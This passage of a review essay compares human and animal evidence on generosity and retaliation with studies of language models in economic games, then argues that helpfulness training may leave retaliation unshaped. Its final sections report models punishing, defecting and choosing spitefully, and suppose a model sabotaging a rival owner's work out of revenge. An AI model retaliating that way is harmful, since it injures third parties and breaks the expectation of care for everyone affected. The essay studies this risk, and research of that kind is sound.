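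In experiments by Frans de Waal, capuchins also shared food, handing it to a partner in the next compartment or dropping it nearby, and the partner shared in return. Capuchins therefore both share with partners and harm richer ones, as humans do, but species-level findings can't show whether the monkeys that share most also punish least.

Cleaner fish show that an animal can benefit from punishing others without any concern for fairness. These fish eat parasites off larger "client" fish but prefer the clients' mucus, and a client may leave if a cleaner cheats by eating it. In a 2010 study by Nichola Raihani, Alexandra Grutter and Redouan Bshary, males chased female partners whose cheating had ended a shared meal, and the females then cheated less. The punishment protects the male's own food supply, although he appears to act on the client's behalf.

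## Evidence from the brain, hormones and emotions

Comparing ages or species can show that retaliation exists without generosity, but not what causes either one in an adult. Researchers can test causes more directly by studying how a change in a person's brain affects both behaviours. If giving and punishing rise or fall together, they may share a cause, as strong reciprocity implies. If one rises as the other falls, they could be opposite ends of a single scale. Only a change that affects one but not the other clearly points to separate dispositions.

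Brain imaging is the weakest of these methods, because a region can be active during a choice without affecting it. Injuries, stimulation and drugs can show that a region or chemical affects the choice. The ideal result is a double dissociation, in which one injury reduces only giving and another reduces only punishing. If researchers find only the first kind of injury, the giving task may be more sensitive to brain damage in general. Most of these experiments measured only one of the two behaviours.

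### Reward activity when people punish and when they give

In 2003, Alan Sanfey and colleagues scanned 19 people as they responded to ultimatum offers. Unfair offers increased activity in the anterior insula, which helps process emotions, and in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which is involved in self-control. The insula was more active when people went on to reject the offer.

A year later, Dominique de Quervain and colleagues scanned the brains of about 15 men who could punish a partner for betraying their trust. The dorsal striatum, a region that also responds to expected rewards, was more active when the punishment cost the partner money than when it was symbolic. Men with more activity there spent more on punishing. A correlation among 15 people must exceed about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so correlations detected in studies this small tend to be overestimates.

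Giving also activates reward regions. Jorge Moll and colleagues found this in 2006 in 19 people who could donate to charities, and William Harbaugh and colleagues found it in 2007 in 19 women whose money went to a food bank. In Harbaugh's study, reward regions responded even when the researchers took the money without asking, like a tax.

In *Helping or punishing strangers*, Hu, Strang and Weber (2015) let observers of an unfair division help the victim or punish the dictator. Both choices activated the striatum, and the researchers concluded that helping and punishing share a common neural basis.

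Two behaviours can have a shared basis in this sense without sharing a motive. The striatum responds to many things people want, so it could respond to revenge in someone who wants revenge and to a donation in someone who wants to help. Suppose it is active during both behaviours in 90% of pairs that share a motive and in 80% of pairs that don't. Seeing that activity would then raise the probability of a shared motive from 50% to only 53%.

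Differences in brain activity are also hard to interpret, but one is relevant to retaliation. *Video games as stimuli in neuroimaging studies*, a recent minireview, describes an experiment in which the anterior insula responded to unfair offers whether they affected the participant or someone she was playing for. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, in the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, responded only when the offer was unfair to her, and more strongly when she rejected it. People may therefore process unfair treatment of themselves somewhat differently from unfair treatment of others.

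### Stimulation that changes rejections but not judgements

In *Diminishing Reciprocal Fairness by Disrupting the Right Prefrontal Cortex* (2006), Knoch, Pascual-Leone and colleagues used magnetic stimulation to suppress activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex for several minutes. Nineteen people received it on the right side, 17 on the left, and 16 received a sham version. Each person then responded to 20 offers from different partners, with 20 Swiss francs at stake each time. A computer had drawn half of the offers at random.

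When a person offered only 4 francs, participants accepted 45% of the time after stimulation on the right, 15% after stimulation on the left and 9% after sham stimulation. All three groups considered the offer equally unfair. When a computer made the offer, acceptance averaged 67% and did not differ significantly between the groups. The stimulation therefore seems to have weakened retaliation more than it weakened the dislike of ending up with less. The evidence is modest, because the difference between the right and left sides was only just significant (p = 0.049).

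Neuroscience News' *Punishment Decisions Enabled by Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex* describes a similar result. Stimulation reduced how much people punished wrongful acts without changing how blameworthy they thought the acts were.

These experiments separate judging from punishing, but they didn't measure giving. Knoch and colleagues think the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex helps people override self-interest. If that is true in general, suppressing this region should also make people less generous.

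In a 2013 experiment by Christian Ruff and colleagues, electrical stimulation that increased activity in the right lateral prefrontal cortex made people share more under threat of punishment but less when nobody could punish them. Stimulation that reduced activity had the opposite effects. The Neuroscience News article *Cortex Suppression Resolves Motivation Conflict in Favor of Prosociality* covers another experiment in which, according to its headline, suppressing the region favoured prosocial choices. If suppression reduces retaliation but increases voluntary giving, a general loss of self-control can't explain both effects.

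It is too early to rely on that pattern. *Is the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex causally implicated in prosocial behaviour?*, a meta-analysis of stimulation experiments, describes the earlier evidence as mixed. The effect on punishment may also depend on the person, since it varied with participants' empathy in *Empathy Moderates the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation* (Brüne, Scheele and colleagues, 2012).

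Another region, the right temporoparietal junction, helps people take another person's perspective and may affect offers without affecting rejections. In *Functions of the right DLPFC and right TPJ*, suppressing this region led to fairer ultimatum offers but didn't change responders' decisions. In *No Change in Social Decision-Making Following Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation*, Blair-West, Hoy and colleagues (2018) stimulated it in 34 volunteers and found no effect on ultimatum decisions. A fair ultimatum offer may reflect fear of rejection, so neither experiment isolates generosity.

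### Brain damage that lowers guilt

Krajbich and colleagues (2009), in *Economic Games Quantify Diminished Sense of Guilt in Patients*, provide the most direct evidence on the question because they estimated both guilt and envy in the same people, six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. The patients played dictator, ultimatum and trust games. They gave significantly less than control participants and were less trustworthy.

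The patients' choices implied a lower guilt parameter, and the researchers concluded that the damage specifically affected guilt, not envy. General confusion is unlikely to explain this, because the patients had normal expectations of other people and their choices were no noisier.

If an injury lowered Ada's guilt parameter from 0.6 to 0.1 and left her envy parameter at 0.8, she would now keep all 20 tokens as a dictator but still reject an offer of 6 out of 20. A single disposition to uphold fairness couldn't have produced both her earlier generosity and her willingness to retaliate, because the injury removed only the generosity.

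But six patients are too few to show that envy stayed the same. Even with unlimited controls, a comparison with six patients has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is larger than about 1.1 standard deviations. Finding a significant change in guilt but not in envy also doesn't show that guilt changed more than envy.

Envy may even have risen. *The role of social cognition in decision making* describes an experiment in which patients with this kind of damage rejected unfair offers more often than comparison groups. They may have been less able to control their anger. Or they may have cared less about money they would receive later, but that should also have made them more generous in the dictator game, and Krajbich and colleagues' patients were less generous. If the damage reduces giving and increases rejection, the results fit a single scale from kind to harsh just as well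 as they fit two separate dispositions.

The loss of generosity is better established. Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues (2024), in *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation*, studied 25 patients with damage to this region, 15 with damage elsewhere and 40 healthy people. Participants could squeeze a handle to earn credits for themselves or a stranger. Patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage earned about 27% fewer credits for the stranger than healthy participants did, but about as many for themselves.

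Damage near the midline was associated with less helping, and damage further to the side with more. This might explain why another study linked damage to the region with greater willingness to cooperate. The handle task didn't let participants punish anyone, so it can't show whether the same patients would still retaliate.

### Injuries linked to giving or to punishing

A larger study comes closer to a double dissociation. Moll, de Oliveira-Souza and colleagues (2018), in *Altruistic decisions following penetrating traumatic brain injury*, tested 94 Vietnam veterans with head injuries and 28 without. Each veteran received $60 and made two separate decisions about each of 30 real organisations involved in causes such as abortion and gun control. In one he could pay $1 to give the organisation $1, and in the other he could pay $1 to take $1 away from it.

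How much patients donated and how much they punished were associated with injuries in largely different brain areas. The researchers then grouped the patients by injury location. This table shows the average amounts that four of the groups spent.

| Location of injury | Patients | Donations | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked to more donation | 23 | $20.0 | $4.7 |
| Linked to less donation | 28 | $9.7 | $4.5 |
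| Linked to more punishment | 34 | $16.1 | $6.6 |
| Linked to less punishment | 22 | $13.5 | $2.6 |

The first two groups differ by about $10 in donations but only $0.20 in punishment. The $10 difference is partly a product of the method, because the researchers used the same patients' choices to find the locations. But the method did not force the two groups to spend similar amounts on punishment. The 95% range for the difference in punishment runs from about −$2.40 to $2.80, so the injuries could still have had a moderate effect on punishment.

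Donations and punishment were not significantly correlated, and the reported statistics imply a correlation no stronger than about 0.16 among the patients. Damage towards the back of the right middle temporal gyrus was associated with less donation and less punishment, so the two were not completely separate. The veterans punished organisations for their missions, not for harming the veterans themselves, so the study is better evidence about costly punishment than about retaliation.

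### Serotonin

In a 2008 experiment by Molly Crockett and colleagues, 20 volunteers took a drink that temporarily lowers serotonin, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells. The drink deprives the body of the tryptophan it needs to make serotonin. The volunteers rejected more unfair offers in the ultimatum game than after a placebo, although their mood and judgements of fairness did not change.

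Bengart, Gruendler and Vogt (2021) found a similar effect in a game in which each player chooses an aggressive or a cooperative move (*Acute tryptophan depletion in healthy subjects increases preferences for negative reciprocity*). They counted aggression as negative reciprocity when a player chose it because she expected her opponent to be aggressive.

Raising serotonin has had less consistent effects. A single dose of citalopram, an antidepressant, reduced rejections in one experiment. But *Tryptophan supplementation and the response to unfairness in healthy volunteers* (Cerit, Schuur and colleagues, 2015) found no significant overall effect in 47 people who took either tryptophan or a placebo for six days. The difference was in the opposite direction to the one the researchers expected.

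Serotonin seems to affect cooperation as well as retaliation. *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* reports that lowering it reduced cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, while two weeks of citalopram made people's choices less self-interested in a modified version of the game. In *Serotonin and Social Norms*, 8 of 16 participants with lowered serotonin used up a shared resource, compared with 2 of 16 other participants.

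Lower serotonin seems to increase retaliation and reduce cooperation, as it would if the two were opposite ends of one scale. But a player who defects in a repeated game, or takes too much from a shared resource, may be retaliating against what others have done or what she expects them to do. A dictator game would better test whether lower serotonin reduces generosity itself, because the recipient has done nothing to provoke the player.

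### Testosterone and oxytocin

*High-testosterone men reject low ultimatum game offers* (2007) linked natural testosterone to punishment and recommended repeating the test with more people from a wider range of populations. In *Testosterone Administration Decreases Generosity in the Ultimatum Game* (2009), Zak, Kurzban and colleagues gave 25 men testosterone and found them 27% less generous than when they took a placebo.

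Christoph Eisenegger and colleagues reported in 2010 that, among 121 women, those given testosterone made larger ultimatum offers than those who weren't. Women who believed they had received testosterone made smaller offers, whether or not they had. A larger offer doesn't necessarily show more generosity, because someone who cares about status may make one to avoid the humiliation of a rejection.

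In 2016, Jean-Claude Dreher and colleagues gave 40 men testosterone or a placebo and let them pay to punish or reward proposers after ultimatum offers. Testosterone increased both punishment after unfair offers and rewards after generous ones. The researchers suggest that it promotes whatever behaviour raises status. If they are right, one cause can strengthen both retaliation and the repayment of kindness, which counts against a complete separation between retaliation and generosity. However, rewarding a generous proposer differs from giving to a stranger who has done nothing.

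Kutlikova, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Testosterone eliminates strategic prosocial behavior through impacting choice consistency in healthy males*, found that testosterone removed men's tendency to be more prosocial when someone was watching. This conflicts with the idea that testosterone makes men seek status, because an audience should then matter more to those who take it.

Other researchers find that testosterone's effects depend on circumstances. Inoue, Takahashi and colleagues (2017), in *Testosterone promotes either dominance or submissiveness in the Ultimatum Game*, emphasise social rank. Reimers, Kappo and colleagues (2019), in *Endogenous testosterone correlates with parochial altruism in relation to costly punishment*, examined whether it mattered that the proposer belonged to the responder's own group, in samples of 61 and 34 men. *Testosterone Administration Related Differences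 in Brain Activation during the Ultimatum Game* suggests that testosterone may help people restrain the urge to punish.

Each of these explanations could be partly right, but small studies that test many conditions will also produce contradictions by chance. At least one prominent finding about testosterone was not replicated in larger trials. A study of 16 women suggested that the hormone makes people worse at reading emotions, but Amos Nadler and colleagues found no such effect in two trials with 643 men.

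Research on oxytocin has had a similar problem. In 2005, Michael Kosfeld and colleagues reported that 45% of men who inhaled oxytocin entrusted a stranger with the maximum amount of money, compared with 21% of those who inhaled a placebo. With 29 men in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference was about 1 to 47 percentage points. Carolyn Declerck and colleagues repeated the experiment with 677 men in 2020 and found no overall effect. The original study was also weak evidence about generosity, because oxytocin did not change how much trustees returned.

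### Genes

Twin studies suggest that genes influence both giving and punishing. Björn Wallace and colleagues estimated in 2007 that genetic differences accounted for over 40% of the variation in Swedish twins' responses to ultimatum offers. David Cesarini and colleagues later estimated about 20% for giving. These estimates don't show whether the same genes affect both. To find out, researchers would need to test whether one twin's rejections predict the other's giving better in identical twins than in fraternal twins.

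Studies of individual genes add little. In *Variants at serotonin transporter and 2A receptor genes predict cooperative behavior*, Schroeder, McElreath and Nettle (2013) had 184 students play a public goods game, first without punishment and then with it. A variant of one serotonin gene predicted higher contributions mainly in the game without punishment, while a variant of another predicted higher contributions only in the game with it. These results concern how people respond to the threat of punishment, not how willing they are to punish.

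They may also be false positives. In 2019, Richard Border and colleagues used very large samples to test 18 genes that researchers had often linked to depression, including the serotonin transporter gene. As a group, those genes predicted depression no better than other genes.

### Anger and compassion

In 1996, Madan Pillutla and Keith Murnighan found that responders' anger explained their rejections of ultimatum offers better than their judgments of unfairness did. This fits Knoch and colleagues' finding that people can judge an offer unfair and still accept it.

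Compassion seems to affect helping more than punishing. In *The Role of Compassion in Altruistic Helping and Punishment Behavior* (Weng, Fox and colleagues, 2015), participants saw an unfair division between two other people and could pay either to help the victim or to punish the dictator, who had made the division. People who reported more concern for others helped more but did not punish more. Among those who punished, people with more concern punished less.

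In a second study, the researchers gave some participants a short online course in compassion and taught others to reinterpret upsetting events. The compassion course increased helping but made no difference to punishment. Unlike the lesion studies, this experiment used healthy people and assigned them to groups at random. But the participants were observers, so the study doesn't show whether compassion would stop victims from retaliating.

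Guilt is harder to connect to generosity, because people usually feel it after harming someone. In *Human neurocomputational mechanisms of guilt-driven and shame-driven altruistic behavior*, for example, participants chose how much to pay someone who had supposedly received an electric shock because of the participants' mistake. People who share a windfall in a dictator game have no such mistake to make up for. The "guilt" that Krajbich and colleagues' patients lacked may therefore be closer to concern for others, as Lockwood and colleagues' results suggest.

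### Which dissociations survive

The best-supported dissociation is between judging something unfair and punishing it. This dissociation appeared in two brain stimulation experiments and after serotonin depletion. It explains how people can recognise an injustice without retaliating, but not how generous they are.

There is moderate evidence that giving and punishing have different causes. It comes mainly from the veterans' injuries and the compassion course, neither of which involved retaliation by a victim. Krajbich and colleagues' result would fill that gap if it held in a larger group, and Lockwood and colleagues have shown that researchers can recruit 25 such patients. If these patients shared less but still rejected low offers at the normal rate, the case for separate dispositions would be much stronger. If they rejected more offers, generosity and retaliation would look more like opposites,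 as the serotonin studies weakly suggest. The testosterone and oxytocin findings are too inconsistent to support either view.

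## How language models give, punish and compete in economic games

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can play the same games as people. A researcher describes the rules in a prompt, asks the model what it will do, and repeats this many times because its answers can vary. Nobody pays the model, so a "cost" is only a loss of points described in the prompt.

Many models in these experiments share generously, and many punish readily. Few studies compare generosity and punishment in the same models, and the most direct comparison had mixed results. Most of the models date from 2024 and 2025, and the newest, from early 2026, are older than the leading models of December 2026.

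### Giving and punishing by the same models

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested four pairs of models from 2024 and early 2025. Each pair had an ordinary model and a "reasoning" version, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Each model played each of six games 100 times. In one game, second-party punishment, the model could pay to punish a player who had failed to cooperate with it. The table shows the results for three of the pairs.

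| Model | Share given as dictator | Contributed to public good | Lowest ultimatum share accepted | Second-party punishment | Third-party punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 96% | 10% | 13% | 98% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42% | 20% | 7% | 4% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47% | 100% | 9% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 30% | 2% | 8% | 74% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49% | 23% | 10% | 90% | 95% |
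| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 28% | 0% | 22% | 79% | 100% |

The fourth pair was Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. In all four pairs, the reasoning version gave less in the dictator game and was less likely to punish a player who had let it down. Reasoning reduced both giving and retaliation, which counts against a complete separation between them.

However, reasoning may simply make a model keep more of its points, and both giving and punishing use up points. In a related test, Li and Shirado had GPT-4o break the public goods decision into steps before choosing. In one trial, the last of the five steps it listed was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest. With 15 steps, its contribution rate fell from 96% to 33%.

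Self-interest doesn't explain the results on the other two punishment measures. In the DeepSeek and Claude pairs, the reasoning version gave less but punished more as a third party and rejected more ultimatum offers, even though doing either also loses points. Added reasoning therefore partly separated giving from punishing in these two families. In the OpenAI and Google pairs, it lowered third-party punishment along with giving. Their ultimatum thresholds also fell, but by so little that it could be chance.

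Individual models also combine the behaviours differently. GPT-4o nearly always contributed but rarely punished a player who had let it down, while DeepSeek-R1 never contributed and usually punished. Across the six models in the table, the correlation between contributing and second-party punishment is −0.10. With so few models, the 95% range is about −0.84 to 0.77, so the true relation could be strong in either direction.

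Giving may not be a single disposition in these models either. DeepSeek-V3 gave away almost half its points in the dictator game but cooperated in only 3 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas.

### Third-party punishment by models and people

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,068 model agents with 1,159 adults. The agents came from only four models: GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, in versions released between January 2024 and May 2025. Each model played 1,017 characters, whose ages, genders and personality scores came from real participants.

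In each of 60 decisions, one player divided 30 points with another and kept 15 to 20 of them. An observer with 10 points could pay a set price of 0 to 9 points to reduce the first player's points to zero. For the human participants, each point was worth 0.01 yuan.

The models punished more often than people did. Where a person would punish half the time, o3-mini would punish about 92% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 98%, based on the reported odds. People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as punishing became more expensive. The models usually accepted an equal split but punished a 16–14 split about as often as a 20–10 split. The price also affected them less than it affected people, and GPT-3.5 punished more when punishing cost more.

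The models seem to follow a simple rule that any unequal split deserves punishment. Concern about relative payoffs can't explain the sudden jump in punishment, because the observer is already 5 points behind the divider after an equal split and only 6 behind after a 16–14 split.

Part of the difference between models and people may come from Liu and colleagues' main experiment, which asked both to rate their feelings before deciding. In a follow-up, asking for these ratings roughly doubled people's odds of punishing and raised the odds much more for GPT-3.5 and the two DeepSeek models. Asking had about the same effect on o3-mini as on people, so it doesn't explain why that model punished more.

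The models had no chance to give, so we can't tell whether the harshest punishers were also generous. The prompts also told each agent its human counterpart's social value orientation, so the researchers supplied a level of generosity instead of measuring one.

### A choice between rewards and punishment

In both of those third-party games, a model could only punish or do nothing. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, let models reward each other as well as punish. In each of their public goods games, run in early 2025, seven copies of the same model played 15 rounds. Every round, each agent chose between a group with sanctions and one without. In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend a token to give another agent one token or to take three away.

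In an earlier experiment by Özgür Gürerk and colleagues, people punished 1.66 times as much as they rewarded. Every model rewarded more than it punished. The ratio of punishment to reward ranged from 0 for GPT-4o to 0.88 for o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting. Llama 3.3 contributed an average of 18.7 of its 20 tokens, slightly more than the human average of 18.3, and rewarded about 17 times as much as it punished.

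How much GPT-4o punished depended heavily on the options available. It used almost no punishment when it could reward, but punished 98% of the time in Li and Shirado's third-party game. Its punishment there may express disapproval more than a wish to harm.

The reasoning models in this experiment contributed less than the others but had a higher average ratio of punishment to reward (0.50 compared with 0.15). The ratio also rises when a model gives fewer rewards, so this result doesn't by itself show that punishment is separate from generosity. An agent that spends 5 tokens on punishment and 100 on rewards has a ratio of 0.05. If it cut its rewards to 10 tokens and punished just as much, the ratio would be 0.5.

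The experiment also can't show much about revenge, because the agents received new labels in every round and could not tell which agents had punished them earlier.

### Whom models punish

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) ran the public goods game from the 16-city study with Qwen 2.5, a family of open models from 2024. The table shows the results by model size, in billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns during training).

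| Model size | Change in punishment received per extra token contributed | Correlation between punishment received and punishment sent in the next round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1.5 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| 3 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| 7 | 0.54 | −0.13 |
| 14 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| 32 | −0.25 | 0.04 |

Three of the six model sizes punished high contributors more than low ones, much like human antisocial punishers in some cities. The largest model punished low contributors more. Teo calls the pattern unstable because it changed with the wording of the prompt as well as with model size.

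Some of this apparent antisocial punishment may come from misreading the task. The prompt listed the other members' contributions, and the agent then wrote a number next to each member to set their punishment. A small model that wrote larger numbers next to larger contributions, without treating the numbers as punishment, would appear to be punishing cooperators.

The punishment an agent received had almost no correlation with the punishment it sent in the next round, which Teo interprets as a lack of retaliation. The agents couldn't tell who had punished them, but neither could the students in the 16 cities, many of whom retaliated anyway. The prompts are a more serious problem, because the punishment prompts Teo reproduces list only the current round's contributions. If the agents never learned they had been punished, the correlation would be close to zero however inclined they were to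 retaliate.

### Defecting against a defector

The study with the newest models, Affonso (2026), *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. Across ten cooperation games, average cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. This table shows how often six of the models cooperated overall, and how often after an opponent had just cooperated or defected.

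| Model | Overall | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.4% | 64.8% | 4.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The smaller models mostly played against other models, while the larger ones, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only against programmed strategies such as always defecting. Because the opponents differed, small differences in overall cooperation are hard to interpret. But the choice of opponents doesn't explain the gap between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Nano, because GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated even when its opponent had just cooperated.

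Opus 4.6 looks highly cooperative and quick to retaliate, but refusing to cooperate with a defector isn't costly punishment. In Affonso's standard prisoner's dilemma, each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns nothing, so a player who defects against a defector earns 1 point more in that round than by cooperating.

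If the opponent defects again and the model cooperates, the model earns nothing and the opponent earns 5 points. If both defect, each earns 1, so the model's defection lowers the opponent's score by 4 points and raises its own by 1. If the opponent cooperates, the model earns 5 points by defecting rather than 3 by cooperating. Defecting may lose the model future cooperation, but it doesn't lower the model's score in the current round.

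A vengeful player, a cautious one and a purely selfish one could all defect after an opponent defects. Affonso calculates a "retaliation rate" from how often a model does this. By that measure, GPT-5 Nano retaliates 99% of the time and Opus 4.6 about 96%, even though GPT-5 Nano defects almost regardless of what its opponent does. The difference between a model's defection rates after defection and after cooperation is more informative. It is 88 percentage points for Opus 4.6 and 1 point for GPT-5 Nano. This shows that Opus 4.6 responds to its opponent, but not that it would give up some of its own payoff to harm that opponent.

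Affonso calls the Gemini 3 models "grudge-holders" because they almost never cooperated after a defection. But these rates cover only the round right after the defection, so they don't show how long a model keeps defecting. The difference between Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.6 is also only about three rounds out of 180.

The last round gives better evidence about why models cooperate, because defecting can no longer reduce future cooperation. Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last of ten rounds, while Gemini 3 Pro's rate fell from 54% in the ninth round to zero in the tenth. Gemini's cooperation therefore seems to have been largely strategic. Opus 4.6 may be disposed to cooperate even without a future benefit, or, as Affonso acknowledges, its reasoning may not have accounted for what the end of the game implied.

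Affonso also concludes that cooperation and hard bargaining are independent. In the bargaining game, two players each demand a share of 100 tokens, and both get nothing if their demands total more than 100. When models played each other, their average demands ranged from 32% to 51% of the tokens and had no apparent relation to how often they cooperated.

This is weak evidence of independence, because only 16 mostly smaller models played each other, and the four Claude models that cooperated about 70% of the time were not among them. Affonso also reports that Anthropic's models demanded between 32% and 41%, while OpenAI's newest models, some of which rarely cooperated, demanded more. This is a slight sign that cooperative models may bargain less aggressively.

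The 38 games included an ultimatum game and a third-party punishment game. Affonso discusses the models' offers but not how often the models rejected offers or punished other players, so the paper doesn't compare generosity with costly punishment. Other researchers could use the public data to make that comparison.

### Giving up points for a lead

Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*, tested whether eight models, including GPT-5 mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, would give up points to get ahead of another model. Each model chose one of four options. It could change its choice after learning whether it was ahead or behind, and again after learning what the other model had supposedly chosen. One version had these options:

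| Option | Points for the model | Points for the other model | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | −2 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| D | −3 | −5 | 2 |

The researchers call this the "constant gap" version, although option A leaves the model 2 points behind and the other options put it 2 points ahead. A model that chooses B over A gives up 1 point to take 5 from the other model. It might do this because it dislikes being behind, wants to lead or is spiteful. A model that chooses C over B gives up 3 points to take 3 from the other model, so its lead stays the same. This second choice can distinguish spite from concern about relative payoffs.

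Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 always chose B. Explaining one of its own choices of B, GPT-5 mini wrote that A would leave it worse off than the other model, while C and D offered the same lead but fewer points. This explanation clearly reflects concern about relative payoffs without spite.

Llama 4 Maverick gave up more points and reduced the other model's score more, which suggests that it sometimes chose C or D. A Qwen 3 model switched from A to C after the other model made an aggressive choice. Ramamoorthy and colleagues say it switched to improve its relative position, but B would have given it the same lead and three more points. Retaliation or spite would explain the switch better, although it could also have been a mistake.

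The researchers' descriptions of the models are less reliable than the data on the models' choices. They call Mistral Small cooperative because it reliably chose B, but say that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 maximised their relative advantage by choosing B. Their score for "self-interest" also rises when a model gives up points. The prompts may have encouraged competition that wouldn't occur in a neutral setting, because they presented the game as an evaluation and told each model whether it was winning.

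### Envy and guilt parameters for one model

Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, used ultimatum games over totals of 2 to 10 tokens to estimate Fehr and Schmidt's two parameters for Gemma 7B, a small open model from Google. Their estimates were 0.454 for envy (α) and 0.542 for guilt (β).

The value of α does not fit Gemma's behaviour. The formula given earlier implies that a responder with α = 0.454 rejects offers below about 24% of the total, but Gemma accepted almost any positive offer. Corazzini and colleagues say they derived α from the lowest offer that Gemma accepted more than half the time, but they don't show the calculation.

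Accepting 1 token out of 10 leaves the responder 8 tokens behind, with a utility of 1 − 8α, where α is the envy parameter. Accepting is therefore better than rejecting only if α is below 0.125. The limit is higher for smaller totals, at 0.33 for 5 tokens and 1 for 3 tokens, but the average limit across totals from 3 to 10 is only 0.34. The model's envy parameter is therefore probably much lower than the reported figure.

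The guilt parameter may not measure generosity, because it comes from the model's offers as a proposer, and the model may make high offers to avoid rejection.

Gemma's β is higher than its α, which Corazzini and colleagues also describe as a reversal of the usual human pattern. But more than half the people in each group that Beranek and colleagues studied also had a higher β than α. Like Ben, Gemma offers close to half and accepts almost anything.

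### Why separate studies can't establish a dissociation

Comparing a study of sharing with a separate study of punishment can't establish that the two dispositions are separate in language models, because a model's sharing and punishment can both change with the game. DeepSeek-V3 contributed 72% of its tokens in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' repeated game, but contributed in only 23% of Li and Shirado's single-round games. It punished in 95% of Li and Shirado's third-party games, but rewarded 20 times as much as it punished when it had both options.

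A reader could describe the same model as generous or selfish, and as punitive or lenient, in any combination, depending on which results they picked for giving and for punishing. A comparison of giving and punishing is convincing only if the two tasks use similar rules, stakes and wording, because otherwise any difference could come from the tasks.

The effect of reasoning also varies between studies. Affonso tested the ordinary and reasoning versions of three models. Average cooperation was slightly lower in the reasoning versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 (39.3%, against 39.8%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (26.5%, against 28.5%), but higher in that of DeepSeek (36.6%, against 31.0%). These games lasted several rounds, so a model that reasoned about its own interests could have found a reason to cooperate.

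Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, had three models play repeated games in English and Vietnamese. They found that the language of the prompt sometimes affected behaviour as much as the choice of model did.

Testing more models helps less than testing more people would, because models from the same company are not independent. For example, the four larger Claude models in Affonso's study all cooperated between 69% and 71.5% of the time. A correlation across 25 models from seven companies could mostly reflect differences between the companies' training methods.

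The studies show that a generous language model can still punish. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave away nearly half its points as a dictator, always contributed to the public good and always punished players who didn't cooperate. A model can also punish readily while contributing nothing, as DeepSeek-R1 did. It is still unclear whether a model's generosity helps predict its retaliation. The best evidence that the two are separate comes from the DeepSeek and Claude pairs, in which reasoning reduced giving but increased some kinds of punishment. Those models are now nearly two years old.

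## Why training for helpfulness may leave retaliation unshaped

Some of the generous models in these games punished readily, and the way developers train models may explain why. A language model first learns to predict huge amounts of text, mostly written by people (pretraining). Its developer then rewards it for good replies to users and for completing tasks such as writing code. The argument that this leaves retaliation unshaped has three premises:

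1. Developers mostly reward models for replies that help users and avoid harm.
2. Few training situations include a rival who harms the model or its work.
3. Behaviour that a model learns in one kind of situation need not carry over to another.

If all three are true, training could make a model generous while leaving its response to provocation as pretraining or task rewards shaped it. The model's helpfulness would then be poor evidence about whether it will retaliate. This doesn't imply that it will, since human writing contains both revenge and forgiveness.

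### What developers reward

Developers put most emphasis on users. In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that it intends to optimise its models' responses for users' benefit. Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, had reached "new highs" on its measures of prosocial traits. Its two examples were supporting users' autonomy and acting in their best interest. A model could do well on both and still treat a user's competitor badly.

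Both companies also ask their models to consider other people. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave, already included preventing serious harm to "users or others" among its goals in the 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, reorganised the document around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. Wrecking the work of a rival's owner out of revenge would go against both values, because the owner is one of those affected.

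Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the old one. OpenAI now lists manipulation by third parties as a source of risk, alongside harmful instructions and failures that originate with the model. In that list, a hostile outsider is dangerous because he might manipulate the model. A tendency to retaliate against him would presumably count as a failure that originates with the model. Mowshowitz also regrets that OpenAI dropped a section on loving humanity and now lets users override the rule about controlling side effects, though the second change may make little practical difference.

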